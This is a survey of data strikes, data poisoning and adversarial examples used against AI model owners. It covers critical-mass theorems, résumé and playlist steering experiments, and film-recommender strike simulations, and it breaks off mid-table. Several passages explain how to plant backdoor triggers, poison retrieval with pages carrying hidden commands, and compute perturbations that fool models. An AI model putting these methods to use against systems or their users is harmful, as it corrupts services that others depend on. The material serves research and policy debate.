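# Withholding data, poisoning data and adversarial examples as tools against the owners of AI models

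## Three ways to act on someone else's model

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Face recognisers, recommendation systems, image generators and chatbots all work this way. Many of their examples are photographs and posts that people put online for their own reasons, or clicks, ratings and messages that people leave while using a service. The model owner is the company or other body that trains or runs a model and decides on its uses. Data contributors are the people whose data go into the model, willingly or not, and they rarely have a say in what the owner does with it.

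People who don't own an AI model can still act on it through the data its owner needs. In data withholding, contributors refuse, block or delete data so that the owner cannot use it. In data poisoning, they supply training data meant to make the model behave wrongly or differently. A person who faces a finished model can also alter an input so that the model misreads it, and such an input is called an adversarial example. These tools work at different stages and require different things of their users, and even specialists sometimes call one by the name of another.

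### A photograph and a forum post

Suppose a woman posts a holiday photograph of herself, with her name, on a public web page and writes a long forum answer about adjusting bicycle gears.

Programs that copy web pages in bulk collect both the photograph and the post. The photograph goes to a company that sells face recognition, and the post goes to a developer of language models, the systems behind chatbots. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) says that large models are commonly trained on data scraped from a wide range of public sources, and that this leaves them more open to poisoning. Withholding data is simplest at this stage. She could have posted nothing, put the picture behind a login, or asked the operator of the copying program not to collect her data, which works only if the operator complies.

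The owner then filters the collected data, removing duplicates, spam and anything a detector flags as tampered with. Poisoned data must get through this filter to affect the model.

Training treats the two items differently. The language-model developer adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model predicts the next piece of text well across a huge collection. Smaller sets of ideal answers and human preferences then shape how it responds. The gear post changes those numbers slightly, and if she deletes it from the forum a year later, the change remains until the owner retrains the model. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "data laundering" for a company keeping parameters that it learned from deleted data. It also cites a precedent against the practice from 2021, when the US Federal Trade Commission forced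 a company to delete both its customers' photos and the face-recognition models it had trained on them.

A large face recogniser usually does not retrain for each new person. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard arrangement, in which a pretrained network turns each collected picture into a list of numbers, which the system stores with a name. To identify someone in a new picture, the system converts that picture in the same way, finds the nearest stored list and returns its name. A person's holiday photograph therefore serves as a reference and may never change the network's parameters. Researchers still count it as training data, because the system can name the person only because it holds their picture.

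The forum post can also reach a chatbot's answers through retrieval, the step in which an AI service fetches web pages before answering. When someone asks about slipping gears, the service searches, finds the post and pastes it into the model's input, without changing the model's parameters. The forum can withhold the post by refusing the service's request, and a prankster can plant a wrong answer for the service to pick up.

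Adversarial examples target a model while it is in use. When a shop camera takes a new picture of the woman and passes it to the recogniser, she controls neither the camera nor the stored references, but she can change her appearance. Researchers have printed eyeglass frames that make a face recogniser mistake the wearer for somebody else. Use also produces new data, because a chatbot's owner may train the next model on what people type. *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* (2026) therefore advises people to opt out of training by default, and to ask separately who may use their material for training, for retrieval and for evaluation (testing how good a model is).

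### What each tool changes

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, write learning as a search for the rule with the smallest total error on the training examples. In the notation now common:

θ* = the θ that minimises Σ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ), summed over every example i in the training set

Here x is an example, such as a photograph; y is the right answer, such as a name; θ is the model's parameters; and L, the loss, is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Withholding data removes terms from the sum. Poisoning adds or changes terms so that the minimum lands somewhere the owner did not want. An adversarial example leaves the sum and θ* alone and changes an x that the model receives after training.

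NIST also mainly divides attacks into those at training and those at deployment. Backdoor poisoning involves both stages. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so the attacker needs control over some training data and, later, over an input. Poisoning also has to be deliberate, so a forum user who makes an honest mistake about gears adds a bad term to the sum but isn't poisoning the data.

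Adversarial examples, and some poisons, rely on a perturbation: a small change to an image, a sound or a text, computed to affect a model more than it affects people. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the standard formula. With the parameters θ fixed, find the change δ that does this:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over every δ in the allowed set S

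The set S limits the size of the change, often by allowing no pixel's brightness to change by more than a small amount ε. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.01 is about two and a half of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image, which few viewers would notice.

A linear model shows why so little can be enough. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked out the most damaging change: nudge every pixel by ε in whichever direction its weight makes harmful. The nudges then all push the same way, and the score moves by ε times the average size of a weight times the number of pixels. Take 10,000 pixels, each changed by 0.01, and weights that average 0.05 in size:

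0.01 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 5

If the system declares a match at any score above zero, and the original photograph scored 3, the altered one can score −2. Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect because the changes it makes to the score mostly cancel out. If every weight were 0.05 in size, noise would typically shift the score by about 0.05, a hundredth of that 5-point drop. With a much larger ε of 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a linear model for distinguishing handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

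For a neural network, the user computes the gradient, which shows whether slightly increasing each pixel would raise or lower the loss, and changes each pixel accordingly. Mądry and colleagues repeat this in small steps and move the result back inside S whenever it falls outside. The attack works, but the reason is disputed, and linearity is only part of the explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks behave less linearly along these computed directions than along random ones, which contradicts the assumption that the network is roughly linear around the input.

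The user needs θ to compute the gradient, but commercial owners seldom publish it. Tools for the public therefore compute perturbations against models that anyone can download and rely on transfer, which means that a perturbation computed on one model also works against another. The owner can also defend against perturbations by training on perturbed examples with their correct answers. Mądry and colleagues write this as an outer minimisation over θ around the user's maximisation. The training helped, but their network for small colour pictures still got only 46% right under their strongest attack.

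### Borderline cases and separate aims

A cloak is a perturbation that hides a feature of the data, such as a face or an artist's style, from a model. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) presents a face-cloaking program of the same name, which perturbs a person's photographs before she posts them. The program resembles a tool for making adversarial examples, but it works by poisoning, because the cloak protects her only if the tracker collects the cloaked pictures and learns her face from them. An ordinary picture that the shop camera takes later then doesn't resemble what the tracker has on file under her name. Vincent and colleagues nonetheless describe Fawkes as a tool for evasion, the security term for attacks with adversarial examples.

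The distinction between poisoning and adversarial examples matters because it determines which side can adapt to the other. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that a person who posts a cloaked picture commits to it permanently, while the tracker can choose its training method afterwards, including methods that did not exist when she posted. With an adversarial example, the owner commits to a model first, and the wearer of the glasses adapts to it. The same perturbation can still serve both purposes. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) computed adversarial examples from photographs of the people to be protected and used them as training data. The resulting model's accuracy on those people fell to 8%.

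Retrieval poisoning is harder to classify. It means planting false pages or comments so that an AI service fetches and repeats them, with no retraining involved. The model's parameters don't change, as with an adversarial example, but the attacker leaves something in public and waits, as a data poisoner does, with no control over who asks the question. NIST treats a closely related technique, pages that carry hidden commands, as an attack on the running system, and attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through one channel. The effect can begin as soon as a service reads the page and can end when the page disappears. If a crawler copies the same page for the next training run, it becomes ordinary data poisoning as well.

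Clothes can also be hard to classify as either poisoning or adversarial examples. *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning* (2021) classifies garments from a shop called Adversarial Fashion, whose prints trigger automatic licence-plate readers, as poisoning. The prints make the reader err on a live input, as an adversarial example does. The resulting junk records accumulate in a database, and they poison a model only if someone later trains it on them.

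People who use these tools may want to damage a model, steer it or hide from it. Damaging a model means making it worse in general, so that its owner or the owner's customers notice. Steering means getting a chosen output from a model that otherwise works. Vincent and colleagues give the example of someone who hates pop music and leaves a pop playlist running in an empty room, so that the service recommends pop to others who share that person's tastes. Hiding means making the model fail on one person while it works as before on everyone else. Shan and colleagues wanted only to hide people, and aimed "to mislead rather than frustrate" because visibly corrupted pictures might alert the tracker.

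Most of these tools can serve most of these aims. People can withhold data to hide (by taking photographs down) or to damage a model (by leaving a service together), and film fans could withhold ratings for a single genre to spoil recommendations only for that genre. But evidence that a tool works for one aim does not show that it works for another. A cloak that perfectly hides a thousand faces may do almost no harm to a company with millions on file, which would leave those thousand people with no bargaining power.

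### Where the ideas came from

Most of the vocabulary comes from computer security, where the person tampering with the model was assumed to be the wrongdoer. Barreno and colleagues, whose main example is a system that watches a network for intruders, sorted attacks by whether they alter training ("causative") or only probe a finished system ("exploratory"), whether they target particular cases or any case at all, and whether they let something harmful through or cause so many errors that the system becomes unusable. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) used the word "poisoning" for a causative attack that injects specially made examples into the training data. Under this scheme, the woman who hides from a shop camera is classed as something harmful that the system let through.

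In *The Fantasy of Opting Out*, Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum follow an ordinary city dweller past cameras in her hallway, at the cash machine and at the crossing. They had argued in *Vernacular Resistance to Data Collection and Analysis* that refusal is impractical when so many essential dealings require data. Their alternative is obfuscation, which means producing misleading, false or ambiguous data to confuse an adversary, or just to make sorting good data from bad slower and more expensive. This is a lower bar than poisoning, because obfuscation can succeed without changing any model, as long as it takes up some of the owner's time or money.

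*POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) proposes "protective optimization technologies", which let people affected by a system act on it from outside, without the provider's cooperation. Its existing examples include Uber drivers who switched off the app together to raise fares, and AdNauseam, a browser extension that clicks every advertisement and needs many users to have a noticeable effect. The paper also designs an intervention for Leonia, a New Jersey town that the navigation app Waze had filled with commuters. The town would change actual driving conditions rather than falsify data. In a map model of Leonia, Waze sent cars through the town once the highway took more than 4 minutes. Slowing selected streets by up to 25% raised that threshold to 5.1 minutes, but also slowed residents down.

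Security research still called people who try to fool a model attackers. In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) objected that a face recogniser cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so making the system harder to fool defeats both. They sketched an escalation in which dissidents move from masks to adversarial clothing and glasses, and the state responds each time, until it gives up on faces and identifies people by their gait or irises. They concede that this scenario is speculative, but it suggests that a tool that works for a while may lead to more intrusive surveillance, a risk that its success rate does not measure.

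### The data leverage framework

Vincent and colleagues presented their framework at a conference in March 2021, and a lot of later work uses its terms. Data leverage is the power people have over an organisation because its technology depends on their data. In a data strike, many people withhold data at once to put pressure on a model owner. The framework rates data strikes, data poisoning and conscious data contribution on three scales. Conscious data contribution means giving data to a competitor, and the framework rates it the easiest of the three to take up.

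| | Data strike | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Barriers to entry | Moderate: services are hard to give up, and strikers get worse results themselves | Higher: costs time, effort and bandwidth; may need technical knowledge and coordination |
| Legal and ethical difficulty | Lower: people may simply stop, though deleting old data takes a privacy law | Higher: possibly illegal, and deceptive by nature |
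| Potential impact | Moderate: small groups achieve little, large groups can achieve a great deal | Moderate: small groups can achieve a great deal, but face a constant arms race with the owner |

Adversarial examples have no column in the table and fit the framework badly. They remove nothing from the owner's training data, so they give the people who use them more protection than leverage.

In the bottom row, "moderate" reflects opposite assumptions about small amounts of data for strikes and for poisoning. The strike rating assumes diminishing returns, where each further batch of data improves a model less than the one before, so an owner with billions of users can lose a small batch with little effect. The poisoning rating rests on laboratory results in which tampering with 3% of a training set, or even less than 1%, changed a classifier's behaviour. Vincent and colleagues called their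 ratings an initial assessment and based them on earlier literature, not on campaigns run to test them. Evidence is needed to establish whether small strikes have so little effect and whether small doses of poison still work outside the laboratory.

They also remark that poisoning "reduces to a data strike" if the owner detects the bad data and deletes them. People with no legal right to delete their records could therefore spoil them so obviously that the owner has to throw them out. But the equivalence holds only for contributors who would otherwise have supplied good data. If the poison came from invented accounts, deleting it just returns the owner to where it started. An owner may also have a better option than deletion. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained recognisers that identified people from their cloaked photographs with high accuracy, so the pictures were still useful to the tracker.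 Someone who posted them only because she trusted the cloak would be worse off than if she had withheld them. Cleaning up poisoned data also takes work, and Ali Alkhatib, a researcher whom MIT Technology Review interviewed for *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you*, wondered whether it would fall on content moderators and data labellers.

The ratings also predate today's chatbots. *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* accepts that larger training sets have made general strikes harder, and focuses instead on scarce data. In a narrow trade, ten people may hold most of the expertise a developer needs to train a model or check its answers. The guide still calls poisoning ethically and legally complicated.

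### What the evidence can show

A theorem can give an exact figure for critical mass, the smallest share of contributors who must act together to reach a stated effect, but only for a learning algorithm that meets the theorem's assumptions. Simulations use real datasets and working algorithms, but researchers simulate a strike by deleting records, so no striker gets discouraged or starts contributing again. Simulations also usually leave out any response from the model's owner.

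Laboratory tests show whether a poison or a perturbation works as intended against a known model. They reveal much less about a commercial system whose filters and training methods are secret, and their results go out of date, since a cloak that beats every recogniser this year may fail against next year's. Field tests on running services can be done without knowing those secrets, but each result holds for one service at one time. Measurements on the web can establish how many sites refuse crawlers and whether the crawlers obey, but not how much worse a model became because it lacked those sites' pages.

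Surveys record what people say they do or would do, which tends to be more than they keep doing. Campaign records also show what the owner did next, but it is hard to tell whether the campaign caused it. When Google announced in March 2021 that it would stop tracking individuals across the web, Vincent thought that tools like AdNauseam might have contributed, but told MIT Technology Review that only the company knows how far a campaign has affected its systems. Legal analysis can identify the statutes and contract terms that a tool might breach, but where no court has ruled on such a tool, any prediction of the outcome is only an informed guess.

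## Theory: how many people it takes to steer a model

One freelancer who rewrites her profile on a job platform has almost no effect on the platform's model, which learns from thousands of profiles. A few hundred freelancers who all make the same change might affect it. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) works out how many it takes under idealised conditions. In the paper, "algorithmic collective action" means people agreeing on a rule for changing their own data so that a model trained on that data serves them better. Technically this is data poisoning, but Hardt and colleagues don't regard it as an attack, because the participants have legitimate interests that differ from the owner's.

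### Why a small share can be enough

Let P0 stand for ordinary data, meaning every possible record together with how often it occurs. A share α of the population joins the group and changes its records by the agreed rule, which gives those records a different distribution, P*. The owner trains on the mixture:

P = αP* + (1 − α)P0

With α = 0.01, one record in a hundred comes from the group. Hardt and colleagues first assume that the owner's model is close to the best possible classifier for this mixture. An ideal classifier gives each input the label that most often accompanies it in the training data, so the group only has to outnumber the ordinary records that look like its own. If its members mark their records in a way that hardly anyone else does, very few ordinary records will look like theirs, however much other data the owner holds.

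### Planting a signal

Suppose the freelancers want the model to tag them as database administrators.

1. They agree on a signal, such as an unusual dash after every twentieth word. Write x for a résumé and g(x) for the same résumé with the dashes added.
2. Before training, each member submits g(x) with the target label y*, "database administrator", whatever her label was before.
3. The owner trains a model f on the mixture.
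4. Later, someone adds the dashes to a new résumé and hopes that the model returns y*.

Success, S(α), is the probability that f(g(x)) = y* for a résumé x drawn from the ordinary population. The theorem gives a minimum for it:

S(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − α)/α] × [((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε)] × ξ

The first bracket is the number of ordinary records per record from the group. ξ is an upper bound on how often the signal occurs in ordinary data. Δ is the largest gap, among ordinary records that carry the signal, between the probability of the most likely label and that of y*. It is 0 if y* is the most likely label for every such record and 1 if some such record always has a different label. ε measures how far the owner's model falls short of the ideal classifier. It is 0 for a perfect model, and at 0.5 the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

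Take a group of 1% and a signal found in 0.1% of ordinary data, with an ideal classifier (ε = 0) and the worst case for the group (Δ = 1):

S ≥ 1 − (0.99/0.01) × 1 × 0.001 = 1 − 0.099 = 0.901

The group is guaranteed at least 90.1% success. Out of 100,000 records, 1,000 belong to the group and all of them carry the signal, as do 99 of the 99,000 ordinary records. At worst, those 99 cancel out 99 of the group's 1,000, which lowers its success by 9.9 percentage points. If the classifier is slightly worse, with ε = 0.1, the middle bracket becomes 1.25 and the guarantee drops to about 87.6%.

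The same formula can be turned round to give a critical mass. For 90% success, again with ε = 0 and Δ = 1, these shares are enough:

| How common the signal is in ordinary data | Share of people that suffices |
|---|---|
| 5% | 33% |
| 1% | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.99% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% |

For rare signals, the share of people needed to guarantee success shrinks almost in proportion to the signal's frequency. These shares are upper limits on the critical mass, so a smaller group may still succeed, but this isn't guaranteed.

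The second step is often the difficult one, because many platforms assign labels themselves. In that case only members who already have the label y* can help, by adding the signal to their records. The guarantee now also depends on p, the lowest probability that the target label has for any ordinary input. For an ideal classifier it is:

S(α) > 1 − [(1 − p)/(pα)] × ξ

With p = 0.1, the 1% group in the example is guaranteed only 10% success, and it would have to grow to 9% of the population to be guaranteed 90% again.

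### Erasing a signal

A group may instead want the model to ignore something, such as the length of a video or a demographic detail. Here g(x) is the record with that detail blanked out, and the group succeeds when f(x) = f(g(x)), so that the detail makes no difference to the answer. Members leave their features alone and change their labels. Each submits the label that is most common among people who match her in everything except the detail. The minimum success is:

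S(α) ≥ 1 − [2(1 − α)/α] × τ − ε/[(1 − ε)α]

The new symbol, τ, is the largest change that the detail makes to any label's probability in ordinary data, averaged over people. If τ is a tenth of a percentage point, a group of 1% facing an ideal classifier is guaranteed at least 80.2% success. If τ is five percentage points, guaranteeing 90% takes half the population. The details that influence the model most, which people have most reason to want erased, therefore take the most people to erase. The last term also reduces the guarantee more for small groups. An ε of only 0.01 removes the whole guarantee for a group of 1%.

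Erasing also requires each member to know which label is most common among people like her. No member can see this alone, so the group has to pool its records.

### Résumés

Hardt and colleagues tested planting on nearly 30,000 real résumés from a freelancing platform, using 25,000 of them for training. They took DistilBERT, a small language model already trained on general text, and trained it further to tag each résumé with up to ten software and IT skills. They repeated this more than two thousand times with different numbers of altered résumés. The signal was a small dash that appeared nowhere else in the collection. To measure success, they put the dash into every test résumé and counted how often the model returned the target skill.

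When the group could change both text and label, it succeeded consistently with well under 0.5% of the training set, or fewer than 125 résumés. When it could change only the text, the model began to include the target among its tags once about 10% of the résumés with that label contained the dash, or between 1% and 5% of all résumés, depending on how common the label was. Even then, the target didn't reliably become the model's top-ranked tag.

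According to the theory, a small p caused that failure. Hardt and colleagues tested this by giving some of the training résumés random labels, which makes every label at least slightly possible for every résumé. The group then controlled the classifier's first choice far more often. Longer training also helped the group, as the theorem predicts for a classifier closer to the ideal, while the spacing of the dashes hardly mattered. The experiments matched the theory impressively well, but no freelancers took part. The researchers chose the group at random and altered its résumés without mistakes.

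### Playlists

A planted signal works only on inputs that contain it. Fans who want a streaming service to recommend a little-known singer to strangers can't plant one in the strangers' playlists, so they need another method. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) simulated a campaign by such fans, using a public version of a model that the streaming service Deezer had used for all its customers. The model extends a playlist with songs that tend to follow those already in it. They trained it on 980,000 playlists by Spotify users, and each simulated fan added one song to one playlist and changed nothing else.

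The song's position in the playlist mattered a great deal. A service shows only the few highest-ranked songs, so weak evidence spread over many contexts produces no recommendations. One strategy places the new song directly after the rarest song in each playlist, where the model has little other evidence about what comes next. The other places it just before a popular song, so that many fans add evidence to the same kind of context.

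Baumann and Mendler-Dünner measured amplification, the share of test playlists for which the song is recommended divided by the share of training playlists that the group altered. When the group altered 0.025% of the training playlists, or about 250, the rare-song strategy reached an amplification of up to 25. At that level, the new song would be recommended for roughly 0.6% of playlists, forty times as often as an average song that was equally rare in training. Putting the song at the same position in every playlist had almost no effect. Random positions failed for the smallest groups but gave an amplification of about 4 at 0.2%. The popular-song strategy began to work at about 0.1% and reached an amplification of 10 at 2%.

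The recommendations stayed almost as good as before for everyone, and no competing artist lost a disproportionate amount, so the method is suitable for steering the service but nearly useless for damaging it. Anyone with enough playlists can also use it, including fans of artists who are already famous.

Participants in either experiment would have needed hardly any skill, since they would only paste a character into a document or add a song where someone told them to. The organisers' job is harder. For the popular-song strategy, they need an app or website that counts the songs in members' playlists. For the rare-song strategy, they need to know how common each song is across the whole service, which the service doesn't publish. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner wrote a program to collect the play counts that Spotify shows in its web player. Although these counts were years newer than the playlists,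 a group of 1% using them got more than 85% of the amplification it would have got with perfect information, and a group of 0.1% got about half. They left building an app to run such a campaign to future work.

### Estimating influence before acting

People who alter their data may risk their accounts or their income, so they have good reason to ask beforehand whether their group is large enough. The original theorem can't tell them, because they don't know ξ or Δ. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, replaced the unknown quantities with estimates from the members' own pooled records, minus a margin for sampling error. The basic margin for a group of n people is:

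√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

Here δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. At δ = 0.05, the margin is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 members and 0.39 points for 100,000. The full calculation subtracts several such margins and uses a much smaller δ for each, so a small group may be unable to promise its members anything even if it would succeed.

This is why a group's absolute size matters as well as its share of users. One per cent of a platform with 100,000 users is 1,000 people, and one per cent of a platform with 10 million is 100,000, who can estimate ten times as precisely. Greater precision makes erasing more effective, because members use the estimates to choose their labels. It improves only the forecast for planting, since members do the same thing whatever the estimates are. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that large platforms may be more vulnerable. That holds for a given share of users,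 but organisers on the larger platform must recruit a hundred times as many people to reach that share.

Gauthier and colleagues tested the method on a million invented car records, with a group that wanted certain sport utility vehicles (SUVs) rated "poor". The method predicted that the group would need about 10% of users, but in training runs just under 5% was enough. They also tested a goal called unplanting, where the group only wants to prevent a particular label. To keep the cars from being rated "excellent", the prediction was again about 10%, and about 3% was enough. The method tends to overestimate the number of users needed, but it assumes that group members resemble everyone else. Gauthier and colleagues admit that people who campaign against SUVs probably own few of them, so their pooled records would describe SUVs badly.

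### Rival groups

A popular platform may attract several campaigns at once. Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, repeated the résumé experiment with two groups that used different characters and aimed at different jobs. Each group succeeded almost every time when it acted alone, but when both were active, the success rate could fall to nearly 25%.

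The cause was the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into units before the model processes it. It treated the two characters as the same one, so the model received a single signal with two contradictory labels. Neither character occurred in the ordinary résumés, which should have made both ideal signals. When the groups used two characters that appeared occasionally in ordinary résumés and that the tokenizer treated as different, they did not interfere with each other, and small groups even benefited. An organiser who knows nothing about the tokenizer can't easily predict which of these outcomes will occur.

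Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, added rivals to the theorem. For an ideal classifier and Δ = 1, their minimum for one group is:

S ≥ 1 − ξ(1 − A)/α − ω(A − α − β)/α

A is the combined share of all the groups, α is this group's share, and β is the share of other groups with the same target. The overlap ω is the upper limit on how often another group's altered records carry this group's signal. The paper uses variants of ξ for both frequencies. Suppose a second group with a 1% share and a different target joins the earlier example. If a fifth of its records carry the first group's signal by accident, the first group's guarantee falls from 90.1% to 70.2%. If all of them carry it, no guarantee is left. Other groups with the same target do not lower the guarantee. A group would need to know the other groups' plans to use this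 formula, so *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) gives limits that each group can compute with only partial knowledge of the others.

Karan and colleagues also found conflicts outside text when they simulated groups of 10 to 50 people who changed their film ratings. Two groups promoting different films helped each other, but a group promoting some films and a group demoting others hindered each other, even when the researchers drew the two groups from viewers with very different tastes.

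### Members who make mistakes

The theorem assumes that every member follows the rule exactly. *Sync or Sink* by Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) drops that assumption and treats the members who make mistakes as a second group with its own distribution. In another version of the résumé experiment, some members used the wrong character and submitted a random label. For a group of 0.5%, success fell from nearly 100% to below 60% as the share of such members grew. When they got only the character wrong, success fell much less for groups of that size or larger.

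Participants' mistakes can do active harm. A group of 0.25% with a 10% error rate did better than a group of 0.5% with a 40% error rate. On a training set of 20,000 résumés, the smaller group had about 45 members who did everything correctly and the larger one had about 60, so the larger group's 40 faulty records must have reduced its influence on the model. An organiser may do better to spend time on clear instructions than on finding more recruits.

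### Owners who train with privacy protection

Some owners use differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one person's data can affect the model. At each step, the owner computes how far each example would move the parameters, shrinks any movement that exceeds a fixed limit, and adds random noise to the total. A number called the privacy budget sets how strict the protection is. At a budget of 1, adding or removing one person's record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 2.7, apart from a tiny allowance for failure.

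This protection also weakens campaigns, because a campaign relies on the combined effect of many individual records. In *Crowding Out the Noise*, Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025) planted signals in résumés, bank records and two collections of small pictures, and found that stricter privacy raised the critical mass in all four. Their poster, *Algorithmic Collective Action Directed at Fair and Private Learning Algorithms*, reports that without privacy protection, about 0.1% of a collection of handwritten digits was enough for almost complete success.

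This resistance lowers the model's accuracy, more on some datasets than on others. In the main experiments of Solanki and colleagues, accuracy on small colour photographs dropped from 86% without differential privacy to 61% at the loosest privacy budget and 44% at the strictest. On handwritten digits it dropped only from 100% to 95%. They found no evidence that any company had adopted differential privacy to resist its users, but they warn that a company could use privacy as a pretext for doing so.

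Solanki and colleagues report on the poster that a smaller group was enough to steer the model when the owner trained it to do as well as possible on whichever part of the population it served worst. Such training makes the model more sensitive to small groups, including organised ones.

### Which assumptions fail for a web-scale language model

All of these results assume that the owner trains on the altered data. That is reasonable for a job platform, which has no other source for its users' profiles. It is much less certain for a language model trained on text from across the web. A crawler may never visit the page, the developer may discard it, and the writer usually doesn't find out. The résumé groups also altered only the small, specialised dataset used in the last stage of training. Solanki and colleagues leave open whether a group would have more influence there, in the large body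 of text the model is first trained on, or in the data on human preferences.

None of the experiments includes an owner who filters the data, but developers of web-scale models do filter. The mixture formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. If a filter removes 90% of the altered records in the example of 1% and 0.1%, the ratio of ordinary records to the group's rises from 99 to 990, and the guaranteed success rate falls from 90.1% to 1%. If the signal occurred in only one ordinary record per million, the guarantee would still be 99.9%. The rarer the signal, the better it withstands an imperfect filter, but a strange character repeated every twenty words is also easy to detect. An owner who deletes the character, both in training and in use, defeats the campaign completely.

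Coordination is the third assumption. Hardt and colleagues consider it with a simple model from economics. Joining costs a member c, a successful campaign is worth S(α) to her, and staying out still brings her a fraction γ of that. Joining pays only if:

S(α) > c/(1 − γ)

If the cost is 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, the group must reach 40% success before joining makes sense for a self-interested person. If outsiders get 90%, the threshold is 200%, which is impossible. Planted signals are especially exposed to this problem, since anyone who hears about the dash can use it without having helped. Workers on one platform can at least find each other, as DoorDash couriers did in the #DeclineNow campaign. People who write on unconnected websites have no common meeting place. They also don't know the size of the training set, which a group needs for the advance estimate by Gauthier and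 colleagues.

The necessary share also looks hard to reach. If a training set holds 10 trillion words and each active contributor has written 100,000 of them, it takes a million contributors to account for one per cent. But a share may be the wrong measure for very rare signals, because the theorem's critical mass approaches zero as ξ does, and in laboratory tests about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of different sizes. Fixed labels are not an obstacle with language models, because someone who writes a phrase and the words that follow it supplies both the input and the answer.

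Finding a rare signal worth planting is still difficult. The freelancers could type the dash into their own résumés, but people who want to change what a chatbot tells the public depend on the words the public uses. A campaign about a well-known company would need the company's name as its signal, and would have to outweigh the many ordinary documents that already contain that name.

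## Simulations: what a model loses when data are withheld

To withhold data, people only have to stop contributing or delete what they have already given. They do not need a hidden signal or an agreed rule for changing their records. Whether the owner notices depends on how much worse the model gets without their data, which researchers can estimate by training the same kind of model with and without it.

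### Learning curves

A learning curve plots a model's performance against the amount of training data. To draw one, researchers train a model on a random fraction of the data and test it. They repeat this a few times to average out chance variation, then move on to the next fraction. The curve usually rises steeply at first and then flattens. *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?* (Vincent and Hecht, 2021) lists examples of these diminishing returns from machine translation, deep learning, decision trees and film recommendation.

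Suppose that a model's error falls with the number of training examples, n, like this:

error = c × n^(−0.1)

Here c is a constant. If contributors remove 1% of the data, the error rises by 0.1%, since 0.99^(−0.1) = 1.001. If they remove 30%, it rises by 3.6%, since 0.7^(−0.1) = 1.036. A model that got 100 of every 1,000 answers wrong would then get about 104 wrong. To raise the error by 10%, contributors would have to remove 61% of the data.

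The exponent differs between tasks. If it were −0.5 instead of −0.1, removing 30% of the data would raise the error by about 20%. The formula also assumes that the missing data resemble the remaining data, which is false if everyone who strikes likes the same rare kind of film.

### Strikes against a film recommender

Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019), in *Data Strikes*, simulated strikes against a recommender that predicts how many stars each person would give each film. They used two datasets of star ratings from the film site MovieLens. The small one has 1 million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people, and the large one has 20 million ratings by about 138,000 people.

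Simulated strikers deleted all their ratings but kept using the service as guests, so it could only show them films in order of average rating. Boycotters deleted their ratings and stopped using the service. The researchers tried 16 group sizes, from 0.01% to 99% of users, with many random groups of each size.

Ordinary accuracy scores leave out people who have left, so Vincent, Hecht and Sen devised a measure called surfaced hits. They set aside a fifth of the ratings at a time for testing, and counted a film as a hit if the person had given it at least four stars. If a user has six hits among her test films, the recommender picks the six test films it ranks highest for her. If five of those are hits, it has surfaced five out of six. The final score is the number of surfaced hits across all users divided by the total number of hits, including those of boycotters, which all count as missed.

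With everyone's ratings, the recommender surfaced 77.4% of hits on the small dataset. A strike by 30% of users reduced this to 76.7%, while a boycott by 30% reduced it to 53.9%. Almost all of the boycott's effect comes from losing customers. Losing 30% of them would alone reduce 77.4% to 54.2%, so the missing data account for only about 0.3 percentage points.

A strike that lowered the recommender's score by 0.7 points removed about half the benefit of personalisation, because a recommender that shows everybody the same best-rated films scored only 1.4 points below the personalised one. On the large dataset, personalisation added 3.3 points and a 30% strike removed 37% of that. On the small one, a strike by 37.5% of users reduced the recommender's performance to that of a method published in 1999.

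Whether an owner would mind losing those points depends on how much money they bring in. Vincent and colleagues cite figures from Netflix, where personalisation made people two to four times as likely to engage with a recommended title and was worth $1 billion. The larger of the two MovieLens collections was also harder to damage, and Netflix has far more data than either.

### Who is harmed by a strike

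Most of the harm falls on the strikers, who lose personalised recommendations completely. In the 30% strike, they account for roughly 30 of the 37 percentage points of personalisation benefit lost on the large dataset. Non-strikers lost only 4.2% of the benefit on that dataset, compared with 25.4% on the small one. The large dataset contains many people with nearly the same tastes, so other users' data can replace a missing user's. 77% of its users had to strike before non-strikers lost as much as they did in the 30% strike on the small dataset.

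Strikes by similar people do more damage to a particular part of the service. Vincent and colleagues had half of a group strike and measured the effect on the other half and on everyone else:

| Group of which half strikes | Fall in hits for the rest of the group | Fall in hits for other users | Ratio |
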